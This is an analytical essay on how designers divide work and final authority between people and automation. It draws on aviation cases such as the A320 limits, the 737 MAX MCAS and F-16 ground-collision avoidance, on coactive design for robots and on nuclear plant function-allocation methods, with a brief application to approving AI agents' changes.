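We can use a device that he describes only briefly to test whether these ideas can settle an allocation. Pilots of small aircraft with retractable wheels occasionally forget to lower them before landing. The light-aircraft manufacturer Piper fitted its Arrow with a mechanism that lowered the wheels automatically when engine power and airspeed were both low. It worked well, but a pilot who flew slowly on purpose, high above the ground, had to keep pressing a bypass switch to hold the wheels up, which was awkward in a manoeuvre that needed both hands.

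The mechanism tolerates error well, since it rescues a forgetful pilot, and it is fairly predictable because it responds to only two quantities. It adapts badly because it cannot distinguish an approach to landing from a practice manoeuvre at 5,000 feet. It is barely subordinate, since the pilot can overrule it only through continuous effort.

Billings accepts that automation may act by itself in predefined situations, as long as the pilot can easily override it. His attributes therefore do not rule out the device, but they suggest a better bypass, such as a switch that stays where the pilot puts it and a light that shows when the device is off. The pilot would then manage the wheels by exception.

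With the new switch, a pilot can turn the device off for practice, forget to turn it back on, and land with the wheels up. Subordination and error tolerance now conflict, and the attributes give no way to decide how many wheels-up landings a convenient override is worth. Billings's rule for such cases is to err on the side of keeping the person in the loop, which would favour the new switch, or perhaps just a warning horn. This rule settles the allocation by a preference fixed beforehand. A designer who wanted evidence would have to count the landings that each version spoiled or saved and assign a cost to them, as in the pump example.

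### What does "human-centred" mean?

The term quickly became popular. Sheridan (1995), in *Human centered automation*, complained that it was fashionable in many contexts but its precise meaning was "not well or commonly understood". He thought some of its meanings probably contradicted each other.

The landing gear shows how easily this can happen. Each aim below is something that people might reasonably call human-centred.

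| Aim | Arrangement it favours |
| --- | --- |
| Keep the pilot in command | Automatic lowering with an easy override, or only a warning |
| Keep the pilot involved | The pilot lowers the wheels every time |
| Reduce the pilot's workload | Automatic lowering on every flight |
| Prevent the pilot's mistakes | Automatic lowering without an override |

A manufacturer could build any of the arrangements in the table and advertise it as human-centred. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2003 human factors design standard contrasts human-centred automation, which supports its users, with automation installed simply because the technology is available. This distinction is a useful warning against leftover allocation, but it does not rule out any of the table's arrangements.

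Sheridan's complaint about vagueness applies less to Billings than to people who borrowed the label "human-centred automation". Billings said which aim came first, admitted that the attributes he proposed could conflict and gave a rule for resolving those conflicts, so his position is specific enough to dispute.

Sheridan's other criticism is more serious for Billings. Like Bainbridge, Sheridan doubted that people do well as monitors and backups, but Billings gives them this job in the fifth step of his argument. Billings knew of the problem and wanted pilots to have meaningful tasks throughout a flight, so that they would never be mere monitors. He also rejected tasks invented to check that pilots were awake, because pilots would resent them and find ways around them. A designer therefore has to find useful work that keeps the pilot alert and that a machine would not do better, and there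 may not be enough of it on a twelve-hour ocean crossing.

In his later report, *Human-Centered Aviation Automation*, Billings (1996) traced the problems to automation that was complex, autonomous, tightly interconnected and opaque. He called for better communication and cooperation between people and machines. His recommendation addresses what pilots know, but not whether they should always be able to overrule the machine.

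### Limits that a pilot cannot exceed

Every aircraft has a flight envelope, the range of speeds, angles and loads within which it can fly safely. If the pilot raises the nose too far, the air meets the wings at too steep an angle and they lose lift, which is called a stall. If the pilot pulls out of a dive too hard, the load can damage the structure.

On the A320, a computer between the pilot's control stick and the control surfaces prevents the wings from reaching the stalling angle, however hard the pilot pulls. It also limits the load and the angle of bank. The pilot can override these hard limits only by switching off parts of the flight control computers. The McDonnell Douglas MD-11 had soft limits, which a pilot could override by applying more force. Boeing also chose soft limits for the 777, on which the controls grow heavier near the edge of the flight envelope but the pilot can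 still exceed it.

Billings favoured soft limits and argued that hard ones put the designer, rather than the pilot, in ultimate command. He cited an incident in which the crew of a wide-body airliner banked to 50 degrees to avoid a collision. The A320 allows banks of up to 67 degrees and would not have prevented this turn, so the incident is weaker evidence against Airbus than it looks. He also cited several cases in which pilots exceeded the legal load limits and nearly all of the aircraft survived, though with damage. These cases are more persuasive, but they leave out the benefits of hard limits, which might have kept some of these aircraft out of trouble in the first place and would have saved crews who stalled because nothing prevented it. Billings conceded that such emergencies are too rare to provide much evidence for either philosophy.

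The case for a hard limit seems good for stalls and considerably weaker for loads. A pilot who sees a hillside ahead wants the steepest possible climb. With a hard limit on the wing's angle, the pilot can pull the stick fully back at once and leave the computer to hold the aircraft just short of a stall. With a soft limit, a frightened pilot has to find that point by feel. Going past it gains almost nothing, since a stalled wing produces less lift. The load limit is different because engineers build wings to withstand more than the legal load, so a pilot about to hit the ground could sensibly exceed the limit and accept bent wings.

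Hard limits may also change how people fly. Rudisill attributes the 1988 crash of an A320 during a low, slow pass at the Habsheim air show partly to the crew's confidence in the aircraft's protections. According to Billings, the crew was flying below the values at which some of the limits cut out. The aircraft also lacked height and engine power, which no limit on the controls could have supplied.

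An interlock is a simpler kind of hard limit. Airliners have one that prevents pilots from using reverse thrust, which slows the aircraft after landing, until sensors detect that the aircraft is on the ground. Hardly anyone wants pilots to be able to override it in flight. But in 1993, an A320 landed at Warsaw on a wet runway with one set of main wheels touching down well before the other. For about nine seconds, its computers did not register the landing and kept the reversers from deploying. The pilots knew they were on the ground but could not override the interlock, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway.

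### Overrides that did not help

The opposite arrangement gives the pilot final authority but does not ensure that the pilot can exercise it. In 1994, the crew of an airliner approaching Nagoya in Japan accidentally selected the go-around mode, which makes the aircraft climb away from the runway. They still wanted to land, so they pushed the control column to lower the nose. In response, the automation adjusted the tail to its full nose-up position. As a protection, the autopilot was designed not to disconnect when a pilot pushed on the column in that mode and at that height. The crew may have believed that they had already disconnected it. The aircraft pitched up, stalled and crashed.

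Rudisill points out that the crew should either have let the automation fly the climb or disconnected it completely. Giving full authority to either the crew or the automation would probably have been safe. The danger arose because the pilot and the autopilot were both flying the aircraft and working against each other, and the cockpit did not make the conflict obvious. Billings's seventh principle, that each side must know what the other intends, fits this accident better than his principle of command does.

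The Boeing 737 MAX is a more complicated case. Its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, moved part of the tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were close to the stalling angle. It relied on one sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings set it off shortly after take-off on two flights, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

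In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) treats MCAS as excessive automation. He says that its designers believed it could not fail, so the manual did not describe it and pilots were not trained to switch it off. The pilots still formally had final authority. They could interrupt MCAS with switches on the control wheel, although it would act again five seconds after they stopped, and they could disable it altogether with other switches. But the first crew, who had about 12 minutes in the air, did not know what was moving the tail.

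The second crew knew more, because Boeing had by then told airlines how to respond. They used the switches that disabled the system, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not move the tail back by hand. They turned the electric power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The crew knew about the override, but it was not enough for them to regain control.

Boeing's later changes show how much designers can do without changing who has final authority. The revised system compares readings from two sensors, acts only once for each event and cannot push the nose down harder than the pilots can pull it up.

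### When there is no time to ask

Automatic ground-collision avoidance, which the US Air Force introduced on F-16 fighters in 2014, reverses the usual order by letting the computer take over from the pilot. The computer compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain. If the pilot has not acted by the last moment when the aircraft can still avoid the ground, the computer rolls the wings level and pulls up. Fighter pilots sometimes faint in tight turns or lose track of which way is up, so they may not respond to a warning. The system has saved more than ten pilots, including a student who had blacked out.

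The F-16's computer can act first, but the pilot can still cancel the manoeuvre. The phrase "final authority" tends to merge these two powers. Airbus's hard limits give the computer more authority, because the pilot cannot cancel them without switching off equipment. Billings expected in 1991 that ground-proximity systems would soon be able to act by themselves, and he asked whether anyone should permit it. Permitting it seems right for fighters. The case is less clear for airliners, where an unnecessary pull-up could injure passengers who are not wearing seat belts, and where two pilots are unlikely to lose consciousness at the same time.

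In a related suggestion, Inagaki argues that automatic retraction of the speed brakes could have prevented the 1995 crash of an American Airlines Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia. When the ground proximity warning sounded, the pilots immediately applied full power and climbed, but they forgot to retract the speed brakes they had extended earlier to descend. A pilot is very unlikely to want full power and speed brakes together, so a machine that retracted the brakes would be carrying out the pilot's latest intention. This takes a decision away from the pilot in a narrow sense, but probably gives the pilot more control over what the aircraft does.

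Take-offs are a harder test, because the pilot is conscious, trained and paying attention. Before each take-off, the crew calculates a decision speed called V1. If an engine fails below V1, the aircraft can stop on the remaining runway. Above V1, the crew should continue the take-off on the other engine or engines.

Suppose an engine fails at V1, when the aircraft is moving at 75 metres a second. Braking slows the aircraft by 3 metres a second every second, so a pilot who brakes at once needs about 940 metres to stop. If the pilot hesitates for two seconds while the aircraft is still gaining a metre a second every second, it travels 152 metres and reaches 77 metres a second. Stopping then takes another 988 metres, for a total of 1,140. The delay adds about 200 metres, and the runway may not be long enough. These figures are invented, but stopping late can in practice be more dangerous than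 taking off with a failed engine.

Inagaki analysed this decision with a mathematical model that compared the expected losses of giving authority to the pilot or the computer. He concluded that neither should have it throughout the take-off. Well below V1, the pilot should decide, since there is time to judge whether an alarm is genuine. Very close to V1, if the pilot might hesitate, it can be better for the computer to decide. Inagaki recognised that this may conflict with human-centred automation, but argued that only models and experiments, not qualitative discussion, can settle the matter.

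He is right that the answer depends on quantities such as how often alarms are false and how long pilots hesitate. These are hard to measure for events that most pilots meet only in a simulator. A model can estimate how often a computer would wrongly abandon a take-off, but it cannot determine who should answer for any deaths that result.

Airliners already use a compromise in which a warning is delayed. If sensors detect an engine fire after V1, the fire bell stays silent until the aircraft has climbed to a certain height, such as 400 feet, or a certain time has passed, such as 25 seconds. The captain keeps full authority to stop, but the designer has removed a prompt that might cause a bad decision. This partly conflicts with the principle that the pilot must be informed, but it probably saves lives, because a pilot could do almost nothing useful with the information in those seconds and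 could make a mistake by acting on it.

The cases differ in who could decide, who knew what and how much time there was.

| Case | Who has the last word | Who has the information | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A320 limits | The designer, through the computer | The computer measures the wing's angle; the pilots can see terrain and traffic | Seconds |
| Boeing 777 and MD-11 limits | The pilots | As on the A320 | Seconds |
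| MCAS | The pilots, on paper | The computer had a false reading; the first crew did not know that MCAS existed | About 12 minutes and 6 minutes |
| Ground-collision avoidance | The pilot, if conscious | The computer has the terrain map; the pilot may be unaware of the danger | A second or two |
| Engine failure near V1 | The captain; Inagaki would sometimes choose the computer | Sensors may detect the failure first; the pilots may notice things that the sensors do not measure | A second or two |

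These comparisons show that a person should not always have the last word. If the pilot has two seconds and the computer has better information, insisting on the pilot's decision can lead to deaths. But lack of time does not by itself justify giving the machine the last word. A machine can act first and still let the pilot stop it, as the F-16 system does, and at Warsaw the pilots were right when the machine was wrong, though only a few seconds were involved. A more defensible rule is that the person should be able to stop the machine unless the designer can show that people would use that power badly more often than well. The MCAS crews had more time than anyone else in the table and it was not enough, so the rule must also require that the person can find out what the machine is doing and has controls that work.

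### High automation with high control

Shneiderman thinks much of this argument starts from a false choice between automation and human control. He replaces the single ten-level scale with two separate scales, one for each.

| | Low automation | High automation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **High human control** | Playing the piano, riding a bicycle | Surgical robots, cameras |
| **Low human control** | Clocks, mousetraps | Airbags, pacemakers |

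He aims for the top right corner in most complex work. A surgical robot, for example, lets a surgeon make more precise incisions in organs that are hard to reach, so the automation gives the surgeon more control over the cut. Billings's continuum has no obvious place for this, since it describes the pilot as less directly involved at each step.

Shneiderman does not recommend combining high human control with high automation for every system. An airbag has to open before anyone could approve it, so he accepts low human control there and asks for careful design, extensive testing and monitoring in use. He also warns against too much human control and approves of interlocks, including the one on reverse thrust.

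Although Shneiderman puts human control and automation on separate scales, control over any single decision can still be a trade-off between them. When a camera sets the focus, the photographer does not, but the photographer still has high control over the picture because choosing the subject and the moment matters more than focusing. The two scales thus measure different decisions, with automation high for some and human control high for others. When only one decision is at stake, such as whether to abandon a take-off, they reduce to the older single scale from human to machine control, because the captain either can or cannot overrule the computer.

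Shneiderman could convincingly reply that designers seldom face one isolated decision, and that the single line makes them overlook better combinations. The landing gear seemed to require a choice between the pilot and the device until a different switch improved the pilot's control without removing any automation. His framework is most useful while designers are still looking for options, and less useful once they have found the best ones and must choose whether the person or the machine has final authority. It also gives no unit for measuring human control, so two people could place the same system in different corners. For example, Shneiderman reasonably treats MCAS as a warning about too much automation, but someone else might rate its human control as high because it had an off switch.

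### Final authority over AI systems

Writers on AI have adopted Billings's emphasis on command and Shneiderman's hope of combining automation with control. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, the opening chapter of a handbook on the subject, Xu (2026) says that AI should amplify people's abilities instead of replacing them. He describes a person and an AI system as two agents that perceive, understand and predict events together, but wants the person to keep leadership and "ultimate authority".

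Xu and Shneiderman disagree about what to call such a system. Shneiderman insists that computers are not teammates, and critics of the teammate idea worry that it will weaken human oversight. Xu thinks AI can be both a tool and a collaborator, provided people stay in charge. The dispute is partly about wording, but wording may affect behaviour. People might routinely check a tool's output but hesitate to second-guess a colleague. An experiment could test this by describing the same system differently to different people and counting the errors they catch.

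Xu's condition has the same weakness as the second step in Billings's argument. He asserts that people must keep the final decision, but he also says that AI systems' reasoning is often hard to interpret, that people rely on these systems too much and that their skills may decline. If so, the person with final authority may not be able to use it well. Pilots had this problem with far simpler machines. Gawron cites a 2013 working group that found pilots sometimes relied too much on automation and might be reluctant to intervene.

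Suppose an AI agent makes 300 changes to a company's software and asks an engineer to approve them. If the engineer spends ten minutes on the request, each change gets two seconds, about as long as a pilot near V1 has to decide whether to abort a takeoff. The engineer has final authority but would have little chance of finding one harmful change among the 300.

Unlike the pilot, the engineer does not have to accept the time limit. The company can make the agent stop after every 20 changes, or group the changes by how much damage they could do and reserve the engineer's time for the riskiest. It can also keep a copy of the old software so that the engineer can reverse a mistake the next day. Shneiderman recommends audit trails, detailed records that let people review failures and near misses. These measures would let the agent do most of the work and still give the engineer a reasonable chance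 of stopping it, which is close to what Shneiderman means by high automation with high control. They work less well for actions that nobody can undo, such as sending a payment to a fraudster or publishing a customer's medical records. The engineer has to approve these first, and the agent has to wait long enough for the engineer to understand the request.

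## Designing joint work instead of dividing tasks

The strongest objection to function allocation is that giving a task to a machine creates new work for people. When an AI agent makes changes that engineers used to make themselves, for example, an engineer may have to read its requests and decide whether to approve them. Sidney Dekker and David Woods argued in 2002 that designers cannot give a person's task to a machine and expect the rest of the person's job to stay the same, because the person now has to program the machine, check what it does and coordinate with it. Critics call the belief that a machine can simply take a person's place the substitution myth, a term De Winter and Dodou trace to a 1997 work by Nadine Sarter and colleagues.

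### New work in the cockpit

Suppose a controller assigns a different runway to a crew descending towards an airport. Pilots flying by hand tune the radio to the new runway's beams and turn towards them. A flight management computer, which stores the route and steers the autopilot along it, leaves the pilots with less flying to do. But one of them has to enter the new runway, both should check that the computer has dropped the right parts of the old route, and then they have to watch whether the autopilot does what they intended.

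Automation creates jobs that nobody did before, so a designer who compares how well pilots and autopilots follow a path will miss them. These jobs can affect whether a flight ends safely. Before the crash at Bangalore, for example, the crew left one of their two flight directors on, a mistake that pilots who fly without flight directors cannot make.

Dekker and Woods rejected the "false idea that people and computers have fixed strengths and weaknesses". For example, a pilot's ability to catch a wrong route depends partly on how the computer displays the route, so rating pilots as good or bad monitors in general would be misleading. They advised developers to ask how the person and the machine will work together instead of asking who does what.

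The claim about new work is well supported, but it does not justify dropping the old question. If a flight computer saves two minutes of steering and adds three minutes of typing and checking, the designer should still make the comparison and include the typing and checking in it.

### What the defenders reply

Gavan Lintern replied that nobody who wants to work with engineers can seriously abandon a concrete interest in function allocation. This seems right, because somebody has to decide whether the aircraft will have a flight management computer and what it will do, and a manufacturer cannot build "getting along" without a list of functions. But Lintern's reply supports only the need to decide, and does not show that comparing people with machines is a good way to do so.

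De Winter and Dodou object that theories about how people and machines complement each other give no explicit answer to whether a function should be automated. This is a fair criticism of Dekker and Woods, but function allocation was not much better in practice, because its methods needed performance data that designers often lacked, a problem noted in the 1985 warning that Jamieson and Skraaning quote. De Winter and Dodou's own defence of the Fitts list also weakens their objection, since they defend it as an explanation of past decisions and not as a guide to new ones.

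Their other complaint is that such theories are hard to test. This is true of broad aims such as "resilience", but less true of the substitution myth. Researchers can automate part of a task, leave the rest unchanged and measure whether people make new kinds of error or spend time on new kinds of work. If people rarely did either, Dekker and Woods would be wrong about the substitution myth.

De Winter and Dodou add that the 1951 report had predicted that automation would change the nature of work. But the passage they quote is about which existing functions people would keep, such as judgement and planning, while Dekker and Woods were concerned with functions that the machine creates.

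Sheridan replied in 2004 that nobody had yet worked out what cooperation between people and machines meant in useful terms. This was probably the most damaging reply at the time, because a programmer cannot tell from "make the machine a team player" what to put on the screen.

### A partner that never made mistakes

In *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012) tested what happens when a machine does more of a shared job without telling its partner more. Each of 24 participants from a Dutch university worked with a software agent to find coloured blocks in a simulated nine-room building and deliver them in a set order. Neither partner could see the other, and each could see only the blocks in the room they were in. The researchers programmed the agent to make no mistakes.

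Everyone worked with four versions of the agent. In the first, the person had to command every step, such as entering a room or picking up a block. The second combined some of these steps into single commands. The third could search for a colour by itself, and the fourth did everything after one command. In all four versions, the agent reported that it had finished a task but not what it had seen or what it planned to do next.

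As the agent did more, people found it less demanding to work with but harder to follow. Both trends were statistically significant. Average completion times first improved and then got worse, as the researchers had predicted, but the differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.20). The researchers also point out that 83% of participants were not fastest with the most autonomous agent. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because with four versions of the agent, we would expect 75% by chance. The difference is only two people, 20 instead of 18.

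The errors are more informative. The person and the agent wasted effort by holding blocks of the same colour at the same time almost only when the agent chose its own tasks. This version of the agent also stopped the person from entering rooms far more often than the others did. People lost ten blocks in 96 runs, five of them with this version, but ten losses are too few to show much.

These results support Dekker and Woods on an important point, because the team made new errors even though the machine made none. But the researchers had deliberately left out almost all communication. A message such as "I have the red block" would probably have prevented much of the duplicated work. The experiment compared levels of autonomy, so it cannot show whether a design with better communication would have outperformed every design tested.

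### How coactive design works

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, developed a method for deciding what a person and a machine need to tell each other. It starts from how the two depend on each other when they do a job together. Some dependencies are hard, meaning the job cannot succeed without help, while others are soft, meaning help would make it faster or more reliable, as when a colleague says "Watch your step."

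Meeting one dependency can create another. A guide dog can help a blind person find the way, but the person then needs to be able to tell the dog where to go. This is the substitution argument on a small scale, except that the designer can now look specifically for new dependencies.

The method has five main steps:

1. Break the job into subtasks and list the knowledge, skills and other abilities that each requires.
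2. List the possible arrangements, with one party doing each subtask and the others helping.
3. Rate how well each party could do the subtask or help with it.
4. Use the ratings to find where the parties depend on each other, and decide which of these dependencies to support.
5. Work out what each party must be able to observe, predict and direct, then build it and check whether it has disturbed anything else.

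Observable means each party can see what it needs to know about the other's state and the task. Predictable means each can rely on what the other will do next. Directable means each can influence what the other does, through anything from an order to a warning. The designer should aim for enough of each, since too much information can also cause problems.

In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) had already tried an early form of this analysis on a computer that acts with a person's approval. To approve an action, the person needs to know what it is, why the computer chose it and how confident the computer is. The computer needs the person's approval and any limits on what it may do. They noticed that one of Sheridan and Verplank's levels has the computer inform the person of an action in plenty of time to stop it, but the accompanying list of functions omits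 stopping it. An engineer designing an approval screen for an AI agent could use the same analysis.

### A robot opens a door

A robot might have to open a door in a damaged building while a person far away watches through its camera, with the signal delayed by half a second. Johnson and colleagues rate each party's abilities with four colours, and each colour's meaning depends on whether the party does the subtask or helps with it.

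| Colour | Party doing the subtask | Party helping |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Green | Can do it | May make it more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not reliably | Can make it more reliable |
| Orange | Can do only part of it | Must help for it to succeed |
| Red | Cannot do it | Cannot help |

The ratings below are invented, and a dash means that the party named in the column before cannot do the subtask at all.

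| Subtask | Robot does it | Person helps | Person does it | Robot helps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Find the handle | Yellow | Yellow | Green | Green |
| Place the hand on it | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow |
| Check the grip | Red | – | Yellow | Yellow |
| Turn the handle and pull without falling over | Yellow | Red | Red | – |

The robot sometimes mistakes a hinge for a handle, and the person can correct it. Neither places the robot's hand reliably, because the robot misjudges distances and the person is working with a delay. The robot cannot tell whether its grip is good, and the person sometimes can't either, because the hand hides the handle.

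The last row has a yellow rating beside a red one because the robot may fall over and a person who sees everything after a delay cannot help it balance. Engineers should therefore focus on improving the robot's own balance. For the other subtasks, they can turn the ratings into requirements.

| Subtask | Observable | Predictable | Directable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Find the handle | The person sees the robot's guess marked on the camera picture | The robot always asks when it is unsure | The person can drag the mark to the right place |
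| Place the hand | The person sees the hand and handle from several angles | The robot shows where the hand will go before moving it | The person can change the target |
| Check the grip | The person sees the force on the robot's fingers as well as the picture | The robot always waits after closing its hand | The person can make it let go and try again |

An ordinary function allocation might have the robot place its hand and turn the handle, and have the person find the handle and check the grip. This is reasonable, but it doesn't specify that the robot should wait after closing its hand. If the robot pulls immediately, the person has no time to check the grip.

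Coactive design also seems to retain function allocation, since two of the table's columns rate how well each party can do each subtask. This is the Fitts list's comparison, applied to one robot and one operator. Johnson and colleagues have a good answer to Lintern, but it therefore keeps much of what Dekker and Woods wanted to discard. Their ratings can also go out of date, as the list did, when the robot gets better at finding handles.

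### The hose and the script

In 2013, the US defence research agency DARPA held the Virtual Robotics Challenge, in which teams remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot. The robot had to walk over rough ground, drive a vehicle, and attach a hose to a spigot and open a valve. Johnson and colleagues used coactive design in their team's entry.

The team first tried to automate picking up the hose by recording a successful attempt as a script and replaying it. This failed repeatedly. The robot could not check its own grip, and the script gave the operator no chance to check it. The team then made the script run one step at a time and display each step in advance, so that the operator could check the grip. But an operator who saw that a step was about to go wrong could only abandon the attempt. In the final version, the operator could also change, repeat or skip a step. In the method's terms,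 the team first made the script observable and predictable, then directable.

During the competition, the team used 50 scripts in five attempts at the hose task. Half of the scripts ran without intervention, and eight failed. The operator recovered from all eight failures by retrying, adjusting the robot or using another approach.

One result is a reason to be cautious about removing controls that people seldom use. The operator gave 99% of arm commands by dragging a virtual copy of the robot's arm on the screen, and the other 1% by controlling the joints individually. The team says it would have failed three of the five attempts without individual joint control.

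The team came first with 52 points out of 60, ahead of the runner-up's 39. This is encouraging, but it is not a controlled comparison of design methods, because the teams also differed in their programmers, operators and walking software. A better test would give similar teams the same robot and ask only some of them to use coactive design. One drawback is that keeping a person closely involved requires sending more data, and three of the other eight teams in the published results used less bandwidth.

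Coactive design partly answers Sheridan's complaint, because a programmer can act on a requirement such as "the robot must wait after closing its hand". It answers de Winter and Dodou less fully, because the ratings show which arrangements are possible but not which to choose when there are several. Johnson and colleagues often recommend supporting more than one, which makes a system more flexible but leaves more to build and test. They concede that choosing how to meet the requirements will probably remain "more of an art than a science".

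The method also doesn't guarantee that designers will see a problem in advance. Johnson and colleagues say their table indicated what might go wrong with the first script, yet they changed the script only after many failures. The table may be as useful for explaining failures as for preventing them.

### Counting the cost of coordination

Karen Feigh and Amy Pritchett take a middle position in *Requirements for Effective Function Allocation* (2014). They still ask who does what, but require the answer to account for the work that the allocation itself creates, including coordination. An allocation should be coherent, so that closely connected functions are not scattered between people and machines, and it should match authority with responsibility. Trifonov and Levit cite this review among studies of the coordination and monitoring that arise when people and machines divide control.

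The door example shows how counting coordination can change a decision. Suppose the person finds the handle and checks the grip, the robot turns the handle, and the designer has to decide who places the hand. The robot takes 8 seconds to place it, and the person takes 15. Each time control passes between them, whoever takes over needs 5 seconds to get ready. These figures are invented too.

| | Robot places the hand | Person places the hand |
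| --- | --- | --- |
| Find the handle | 6 seconds | 6 seconds |
| Place the hand | 8 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Check the grip | 5 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Turn the handle and pull | 10 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Total without handovers | 29 seconds | 36 seconds |
| Handovers | 3 × 5 = 15 seconds | 1 × 5 = 5 seconds |
| Total | 44 seconds | 41 seconds |

The robot places the hand almost twice as fast as the person, but giving it the job adds two handovers, which makes opening the door slower. The person is the better choice whenever a handover takes more than 3.5 seconds. Having the person place the hand is also more coherent, because they then already have some idea of whether the grip is right.

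Being responsible for any damage adds to the person's work, because it gives them reason to watch whatever the robot does. This watching takes 18 seconds when the robot places the hand and 10 seconds when it does not. A designer who recorded only who performs each subtask would not count this time as work.

This seems the best position for a designer choosing between a few definite options, because it allows for the work that automation creates and still produces an answer. But designers can count only the coordination they foresee, and Dekker has warned that automation often changes people's strengths and weaknesses in unanticipated ways. A designer might include the handovers but miss the time an operator spends working out why the robot has stopped. Designers therefore need to check the figures against a prototype, much as the hose team learned from its script.

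### Skills as a result of the allocation

The calculations for the door treat the person's abilities as fixed. But if the robot finds the handle every day for two years, the person may no longer be able to find it well enough for a green rating. In a 2026 position paper, Trifonov and Levit propose "developmental function allocation", which counts the abilities people gain, keep or lose as one of the results of an allocation, alongside how well the person and machine perform now.

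They assess understanding, justifying a result, detecting errors, recovering from failures and adapting to new cases as separate abilities, rather than reducing them to one score. Someone may understand an AI system's answer without being able to reproduce it, or notice an error without being able to recover from it. They also record separately whether the person has the authority to use these abilities, since a skilled operator who isn't allowed to overrule the machine cannot do much with the skill.

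Trifonov and Levit give a software failure as one example. An AI system can restore the service by writing a working fix, but an engineer who only installs the fix gets no practice in finding the cause. To protect that skill, the designer could have the engineer propose a cause before the system shows its own. This would be slower, and Trifonov and Levit accept that safety or lack of time may justify giving the answer immediately. They also see no need to protect every task, since people may lose nothing that matters by handing over transcription or routine calculation.

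The effect may be larger for an organisation than for any one person. Trifonov and Levit suggest treating expertise as a stock that grows with practice and shrinks with disuse and departures. In an invented example, a plant has 20 people who can diagnose faults, and three leave each year. It has 120 faults a year, and a trainee becomes competent after handling 40, so three trainees qualify each year and the plant keeps 20 diagnosticians. If a machine takes over 80 of the faults, only one trainee qualifies each year. After five years the plant has ten diagnosticians, although nobody has lost any skill and the plant may have run better throughout.

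The plant's managers could make up the difference with simulator training, or by letting trainees deal with some faults that the machine would handle faster. Either would add a cost that an ordinary comparison of the machine with experienced staff would leave out.

The proposal is untested. Existing experiments on AI and learning show that help can affect what people can do later, but they don't show that designers who count skills as an outcome make better allocations. Trifonov and Levit present no data of their own and describe the benefits as predictions. To test the idea, they propose randomly assigning learners either to attempt a key step before seeing it or to see it first and then explain it. Both groups would get the same final explanation and, after a delay, solve a similar problem without help. An estimate precise enough to rule out a worthwhile benefit would count against the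 idea.

This would be a good test of when a tutor should reveal an answer. Its results would apply less to the plant, where experienced staff need to keep a skill for years and trainees learn from real faults. Testing the proposal there would mean giving comparable teams different task allocations, following them long enough to see their skills change, and then switching the machine off to see how they manage without it.

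## How regulated industries make and check the decision

Designers of nuclear plants have to justify an allocation in advance, on paper and in a simulator, because it would be unsafe to switch off a reactor's safety systems to see how the operators manage without them. A regulator then checks the designers' reasons. Aviation authorities and European AI law also require reasons, but for different parts of the decision.

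### What a nuclear applicant must describe

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviews how companies allocate functions but does not allocate them itself. A company that wants to build or modify a plant submits its human factors work, and NRC staff compare it with a review model called NUREG-0711. Revision 3, *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2012), has twelve elements, which run from planning the programme and reviewing experience at earlier plants to monitoring how operators perform once the plant is running. Function allocation is part of the third. According to *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* (2025), a review by NRC staff, Revision 3 was still in use at the end of 2025, and its main technical basis for allocation dates from 1983.

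If a large pipe breaks and a reactor starts to lose its cooling water, the plant has to pump in more before the fuel overheats. An applicant first describes this function without saying who or what performs it. The headings below come from Revision 2 of the model, as reproduced in Mitsubishi Heavy Industries' *Functional Requirements Analysis and Function Allocation Implementation Plan* (2014), which covers the US-APWR reactor design. The entries for emergency cooling are simplified.

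| What the applicant describes | Emergency cooling |
| --- | --- |
| Purpose | Keep the fuel covered with water |
| Sign that the plant needs the function | Pressure in the cooling system falls |
| Sign that it is available | The tank is full and the pumps have power |
| Sign that it is operating | Water flows through the injection pipes |
| Sign that it is achieving its purpose | The water level in the reactor returns to normal |
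| Sign that it can stop | Level, pressure and temperature stay within limits |

The applicant then identifies a success path, a set of equipment that can do the job, such as a tank, pumps and valves. The applicant keeps breaking the function down until each item is a piece of equipment, some software or a human action. This is slow, but it produces items specific enough to allocate, which a function as broad as "emergency cooling" is not.

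### Who starts the pumps, and who stops them?

The most detailed procedure for the next step is in Pulliam, Price and colleagues (1983), *A Methodology for Allocating Nuclear Power Plant Control Functions*, which they wrote for the NRC. A small team takes one function at a time and works through a fixed order of questions, condensed here:

1. Is automation mandatory, because the conditions would harm people, the task is beyond them, or law or safety policy demands it?
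2. If so, is automation feasible?
3. Is a person mandatory, because a law or labour agreement says so, the decision concerns plant policy, or automation is not feasible?
4. If so, can a person do it?
5. Does the function need splitting before anyone can allocate it?
6. Would automation do all of it better?
7. Would a person do all of it better?
8. Should person and machine take different steps, such as sensing, interpreting and deciding?
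9. Should the crew have some of the work to keep it occupied, interested and informed?
10. If nothing has settled the matter, which option costs less or suits the designer?

For emergency cooling, the answer to the opening question is "partly". After a large break, a crew may not have time to work out what has happened, so the pumps must start automatically. That reason does not apply to deciding when to stop them. The team therefore splits the function and puts each part through the questions again. One plausible outcome follows.

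| Part of the function | Question that settles it | Allocation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start the pumps and open the valves | 1 and 2 | Machine |
| Check that water reaches the fuel | 8 | Machine measures flow and level, crew judges whether the readings make sense |
| Switch to another water source when the tank runs low | 8 | Machine warns and prepares the valves, crew confirms |
| Reduce or stop the flow | 7 | Crew, following written conditions |

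The answer in the third row could easily have been different. If the tank lasts 30 minutes and the switch takes five, people can make the switch in time, so automation is not mandatory. A team might still prefer automation because the crew will be busy. Pulliam and colleagues offer no formula for this choice. They say that reliable tools for measuring probable human performance do not exist, so the team must fall back on expert judgement.

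The last row matters as much as the first. At Three Mile Island in 1979, emergency cooling started automatically, but the operators cut back the flow because a misleading indication made them think the system held too much water, and part of the core melted. The automatic start had worked, so a designer who had allocated only "start emergency cooling" would have found nothing wrong.

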